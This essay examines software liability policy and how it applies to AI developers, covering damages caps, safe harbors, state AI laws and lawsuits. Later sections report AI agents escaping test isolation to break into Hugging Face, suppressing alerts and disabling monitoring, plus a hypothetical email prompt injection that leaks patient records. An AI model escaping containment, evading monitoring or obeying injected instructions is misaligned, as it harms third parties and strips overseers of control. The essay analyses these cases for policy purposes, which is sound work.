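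Stewart Scott responded for the Initiative in DFRLab's *The Great Despiser* (January 2024). He found BSA's recommendations reasonable but objected to seven of its arguments. BSA warned that converting code to memory-safe languages would create other vulnerabilities, but named none of comparable scale. It said that many developers lacked experience with memory-safe languages, although the four most popular languages, Java, Python, JavaScript and C#, are all memory-safe. It also said that customers are slow to install new versions, which would be an equally good argument against releasing patches.

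Scott's criticism applies most directly to BSA's argument about innovation, which was that money spent on conversion could not be used to "invent the next security technology". He replied that removing a whole class of flaws also saves the money companies would have spent fixing them. BSA had given no figures for either the cost or the savings, though its members were well placed to collect them. BSA (2024) continued to support strategic adoption the following month. Scott's article is a good reason to ask BSA for data on liability too, but it does not show that liability would be cheap.

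### Ruinous damages

In *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Micah Musser (2025), a law student at New York University, objects that damages from a single flaw could bankrupt a vendor. Every customer runs the same code, so a bad update or a large attack can hit all of them within hours. The losses then spread to people who never dealt with the vendor, such as passengers whose flights are grounded by an outage. Software markets are also concentrated. Four companies hold more than half the market for software that protects individual computers, and bankrupting one of them could leave customers less secure.

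The Solarium cap might not solve the problem, because it is unclear whether the 15 percent applies to each plaintiff or to all of them together. Suppose a flaw in the $200 million vendor's software costs 100 customers $2 million each. If the cap applies to each plaintiff, every claim falls below the $30 million limit and the vendor owes $200 million, a full year's revenue. If it applies to the total, the first 15 customers to win judgments could take the whole $30 million and leave the other 85 with nothing. The wording favors a separate cap for each plaintiff, since it refers to the damages of "an entity" that suffers harm, but a court could read it either way.

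Musser considered several remedies. Congress could begin with products such as medical devices, where physical injury is a serious risk but mass harm is less likely. It could ban class actions, but then individuals with small losses would almost never sue. It could also limit suits to a vendor's direct customers, which would protect open-source developers who do not sell their work.

Another of Musser's remedies would let the vendor move all the claims into a single mandatory class action, in which a court divides a limited fund among the victims. Victims would no longer have to race to sue first, and large customers could not sue separately for more. Musser describes the limit first as a share of revenue and later as a share of profits. Under the profit version, a vendor with $200 million in revenue and no profit would have an empty fund.

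A law with a safe harbor still needs such a limit. As Musser argued, if every vendor always qualified for the safe harbor, its requirements would be too weak to improve security. Some vendors will therefore fall outside it, and the law has to settle what they owe.

### Checklists and attackers backed by states

Another objection is that companies will do whatever earns legal protection, whether or not it makes their products safer. BSA criticized laws that reward "box-checking", though it was writing about cybersecurity policy in general. The criticism applies especially to the safe harbor that BSA itself had requested, because a company would earn protection by completing a list of practices. Dempsey's floor partly answers the objection because it is based on known weaknesses in the product, regardless of what the vendor's paperwork shows. Brackett and Roberts would have the certifying agency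 keep its list current, which helps only if the agency has the staff and independence to do so.

Unnamed critics cited by The Record also argued that it is unfair to punish a company for a flaw that an attacker deliberately exploited. Food companies and carmakers rarely face that situation. The argument is strongest when the attacker works for a government. Brackett and Roberts agreed that companies cannot achieve perfect security against such attackers at a reasonable cost, and gave this as one reason for their safe harbor.

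But a vendor that can't stop every spy can still take reasonable precautions. When the research group Citizen Lab found traces of an NSO attack on a phone and sent them to Apple, Apple promptly released a patch. A company that received the same warning and did nothing would be at fault no matter who the attacker was. The Solarium bill makes roughly this distinction. Its exclusion for unknown flaws covers many of the most sophisticated attacks, but its 90-day rule still applies to known flaws.

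### The Initiative's own doubts

The Initiative published *Three Questions on Software Liability* in September 2023, six months after the strategy appeared. In it, Hamin, Herr and Scott (2023) supported liability but asked how anyone would know whether it was working.

The main difficulty for Hamin and colleagues was that nobody can measure how much security is enough. The number of incidents may rise each year, but so does the number of computers, and a few catastrophes can matter more than thousands of small breaches. Companies may be spending too little on security or spending the money badly, or preventing more incidents may cost more than the harm they cause. They thought the available data could not show which explanation was right.

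This uncertainty makes it hard to set damages. Vendors will treat damages that are too low as a cost of doing business, while damages that are too high may destroy companies that could have improved. The amount that compensates a victim may also differ from the amount that changes a vendor's behavior. A safe harbor avoids some of these calculations, but its drafters still have to decide which practices are worth their cost.

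Hamin and colleagues also worried that a safe harbor takes too little account of where customers use the software, as when a hospital and a flower shop use the same email program. Requirements strict enough for a hospital could burden a startup testing a product with a few users.

The remaining question was why existing penalties had not worked. A 2021 breach at the phone company T-Mobile affected 76.6 million customers. The company settled a class action for $350 million and agreed to spend another $150 million on security. It suffered two more breaches before mid-2023, one of which exposed information from 37 million accounts.

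The $350 million was less than half a percent of T-Mobile's annual revenue. The same share would be less than $1 million for the $200 million vendor, compared with the Solarium bill's maximum of $30 million for a single claim. The settlement may have been too small to change much. Hamin and colleagues also asked whether T-Mobile had spent the security money badly or had deeper problems that money alone would not fix. The new breaches came within about two years of the old one, so the spending may not have had time to work.

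T-Mobile's case is an imperfect comparison for software liability because the company paid for losing its customers' data, not for selling them insecure software. Data breach laws and regulators already put some pressure on such companies, while software vendors can disclaim most of their liability in a license, so Hamin and colleagues thought even basic liability could be a "step-change" for vendors.

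## How far the arguments apply to AI developers

The Initiative's main writings on liability deal with security flaws. In their 2023 essay, Hamin and colleagues noted that software liability could extend to AI, but they understood the Biden administration to mean liability only for vulnerabilities. The 2024 study had the same limit.

In August 2024, the Initiative published *AI in cyber and software security*, in which Hamin, Lin and Herr (2024) suggested that policymakers might shift more of the cost of integrating AI safely onto the companies that make it. They cited software as a warning of what happens when vendors profit from a technology but face no consequences if it is unfit for its purpose. They also thought blaming users for trusting AI too much was poor policy. In an experiment they described, only 3 percent of programmers with an AI assistant wrote secure encryption code, compared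 with 22 percent of those without one. The experiment tested an older generation of assistants, but the argument about users does not depend on its results.

The paper proposed no liability rule for AI developers. Lawmakers have proposed such rules, for example in the AI LEAD Act, and families have sued developers over deaths linked to chatbots. Hamin, Lin and Herr did not go through the choices in the Initiative's liability study one by one, so how each choice applies to AI is mostly inference.

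### Standards, audits and company size

A software vendor can point to the SSDF as evidence of careful development. The nearest American equivalent for AI is probably a supplement to the SSDF that NIST published in July 2024. It mostly covers protecting a model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, from theft and tampering. It includes no standard for how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it.

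State laws leave much of that judgment to the developers. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of advanced models to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose similar duties (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident (Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)).

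Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national compliance standard. The laws standardize what developers disclose much more than how much care they take. A judge in a negligence case could treat a developer's published framework as evidence of reasonable care, but that would favor developers whose frameworks promise the least.

California legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). "Due care" is a term from negligence law, but a finding does not by itself give anyone a right to sue. Senators negotiating a federal bill in September 2026 wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington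 block unsafe models*, 2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits, which few writers in the Initiative's study discussed. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the law and its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of advanced models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer with a weak framework could presumably still pass, because the auditor checks compliance and does not certify that the model is safe. The law gives individuals no right to sue over AI harm (Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*).

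A federal discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require two audits a year and shield the auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The shield might attract more auditors to a new field, but it would remove one of their reasons to be thorough. The draft would restrict state laws for three years (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

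All three state laws put their main duties on large developers. New York's, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The argument for sparing small software vendors was the cost of compliance. The same argument works for AI only while dangerous models are too expensive for small companies to build. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

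### Harm and responsibility

The economic loss rule, which was an obstacle for the parts distributor, does not stop people from suing AI developers over injuries and deaths. Several families have sued OpenAI after relatives who had confided in ChatGPT killed themselves, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death among their claims. Plaintiffs in a group of cases that California's courts are handling together also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, according to the National Law Review. Florida's attorney general brought negligence and strict liability claims against the company in June 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

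These plaintiffs still face the question of whether software is a product. Character.AI, a chatbot company that a bereaved mother sued in Florida, argued that product liability does not cover services or intangible ideas, and that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's words (George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026)). The software industry has long used the argument about services, but the one about speech would be much less useful to the vendor of a warehouse program.

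The EU's directive on defective products counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies from December 9, 2026 and allows individuals to bring strict liability claims.

Responsibility is harder to assign for AI than for ordinary software. Suppose the vendor of a hospital's scheduling program adds an AI model, built by another company, that reads email and books operations. A criminal sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the model replies with patient records. The 2023 strategy would place responsibility on whoever could best have prevented this. The developer sold a model that could follow such hidden instructions. The scheduling vendor (the deployer) let the model send records without anyone's approval. The hospital may have had no say in either decision.

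Hamin, Lin and Herr warned about hidden instructions of this kind and wrote that the risk grows as companies give models more access with less supervision. By that reasoning, the scheduling vendor should bear at least part of the loss. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), a bill, would hold deployers liable less often. It would make a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially changes the product or causes the harm by intentionally misusing the product contrary to the warranty. Connecting an unmodified model to patient records might count as neither.

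### Patches and open models

The Solarium bill's 90-day deadline depends on a vendor being able to find and replace the faulty code, but a language model's answer does not come from any particular line of code. Developers may therefore argue, as the National Law Review points out, that courts cannot apply the usual test for a design defect, which is whether a feasible alternative design existed.

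A developer can respond to a dangerous behavior by retraining the model, filtering its answers or cutting off its access to other systems. Retraining may make the behavior rarer without eliminating it, and may alter other behavior too. A court applying a 90-day deadline would therefore have trouble deciding whether the developer had fixed the problem. It could more easily decide whether the developer had tested for the behavior, investigated reports of it and restricted the model in the meantime. Those are questions about reasonable care, so the difficulty of patching a model is a reason to prefer a negligence standard to a fixed deadline.

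An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every customer at once, whereas the scheduling vendor relied on the hospital to install its March patch, and the hospital didn't. A developer loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hamin, Lin and Herr thought open models made it easier for researchers and customers to test how far they could trust AI. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what they do.

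The Initiative's concern that liability would discourage hobbyists and academics from sharing code applies to a student who publishes a modified model, but much less to a company such as Meta, whose Llama models Hamin, Lin and Herr mention. A deployer would have trouble vetting an open-weight model the way the Initiative wanted vendors to vet open-source components. An engineer can check a component's source code for mistakes, but can learn very little from a model's weights about how it will behave. The deployer can test the model but will seldom know as much about its training as the developer does.

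### Safe harbors for AI developers

At least two American bills would offer AI developers a safe harbor, mainly in exchange for publishing information about their products. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the first in June 2025. Suppose a doctor relies on an AI product that misreads a scan, and the patient sues. Under U.S. Congress' *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), the developer would be immune if it had published the instructions that shape the product's behavior and a description of its training data, testing and limitations, and had given doctors clear documentation of known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

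A developer that discovers a serious new type of failure has 30 days to update these documents. It loses its immunity only if missing the deadline causes later harm. Unlike a vendor under the Solarium bill, it does not have to fix the product. This lighter duty makes sense when nobody yet knows how to correct the failure, but it gives the same immunity to a developer that could easily correct the failure and chooses not to.

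The other bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, applies when an advanced model causes or materially enables at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the AI itself that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be liable if it had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on its tests.

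The protocol must summarize the developer's testing, its risk thresholds and its precautions, among other things, but the bill sets no minimum for any of them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements set under the EU's AI Act or by letting a federal agency test its models.

OpenAI supported Illinois's SB3444, which critics consider unusually permissive (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*). The bill has not advanced since May 2026, when the state senate sent it back to the Assignments committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Under the bill, a careless developer could be liable for injuring 99 people but immune for injuring 100. A cap on damages would address Musser's worry about bankrupting software vendors, which is perhaps the best argument for such a rule, while still allowing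 victims some compensation.

Other lawmakers want to make suits easier to bring. Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October 2026 to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress the following month and are preparing AI bills that address company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

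### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of the escape for weeks, broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

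OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. He wants the court to stop the alleged practices, make the defendants give up any profits from them, and penalize each defendant $2,500 for each violation of the competition law (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each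 of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count in other ways, but the orders and the loss of profits would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

If Hugging Face sued for its own losses under a negligence rule, it would have to prove that OpenAI owed outsiders a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the losses. Bonta's allegations about missed warnings and poor monitoring would be the core of the case. OpenAI might cite Pusateri's remark to argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but the tugboat owners made a similar argument in 1932 and lost. OpenAI could not easily object that a vendor should not pay for a criminal's actions, since the attackers were its own agents.

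OpenAI might also blame Hugging Face's security. The agents got in with stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, which Hugging Face could hardly have patched. The economic loss rule might be a bigger obstacle. Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, but if its own losses were the costs of investigation and repair, a court could treat them as purely financial and apply the rule.

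Under strict product liability, Hugging Face would not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine fits the case badly because OpenAI was testing these models and had not sold them. Hugging Face might do better with an older doctrine that imposes strict liability for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. It would have to persuade a court that testing these agents was such an activity and that the testing caused its losses.

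To use a safe harbor, OpenAI would have to prove that it had followed the listed practices. The practices for testing might sensibly include isolation, limits on internet access and constant monitoring, all of which OpenAI has said it is strengthening. If it broke its own policies, as Bonta alleges, it would probably not qualify. Its monitoring records might not be enough to prove compliance, because OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Neither of the AI safe-harbor bills would help OpenAI, because the RISE Act covers professional services and the break-in fell far short of the Illinois bill's definition of a catastrophe.

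### Faster discovery of ordinary flaws

AI also affects vendors whose products contain no AI. In 2024 Hamin, Lin and Herr found mixed evidence on whether language models could discover vulnerabilities well enough to matter. They expected defenders and criminals to benefit from the same tools, and thought the best policy might be to get defenders to adopt them first. OpenAI's agents have since found and exploited a new vulnerability without human direction.

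Negligence law could encourage vendors to search their code with AI tools. Once these tools can find a flaw cheaply, a vendor that ships it without having run one looks careless, much like the tugboat owners without radios in the T.J. Hooper case. More flaws would also count as easy to find under Dempsey's proposal. The Solarium bill might instead discourage searching, because it excludes flaws that nobody has found. A vendor that searched its own code would face deadlines to fix what it found, which a rival could avoid by not searching.

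The deadline may also become impossible to meet. Suppose researchers with AI tools report 900 flaws in the inventory program in one week, and the vendor can repair and test five a day. Even working at full capacity, it will have fixed only 450 by day 90 and missed the deadline for the rest. A longer deadline would protect that vendor but give criminals more time to find the same flaws. A better test would be whether the vendor repaired the most dangerous flaws first, as the SSDF already recommends, and whether it had enough engineers for the amount of code it sells.

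Customers would have to install all these patches. A hospital that falls a month behind on hundreds of updates is less clearly at fault than one that ignored a single patch. Hamin, Lin and Herr suggested that AI might help install patches too, but warned that an AI system able to change anything on a company's network would need to be extremely trustworthy. Until such systems are reliable, a court dividing the blame would have to decide how much patching it could reasonably expect of a small hospital.
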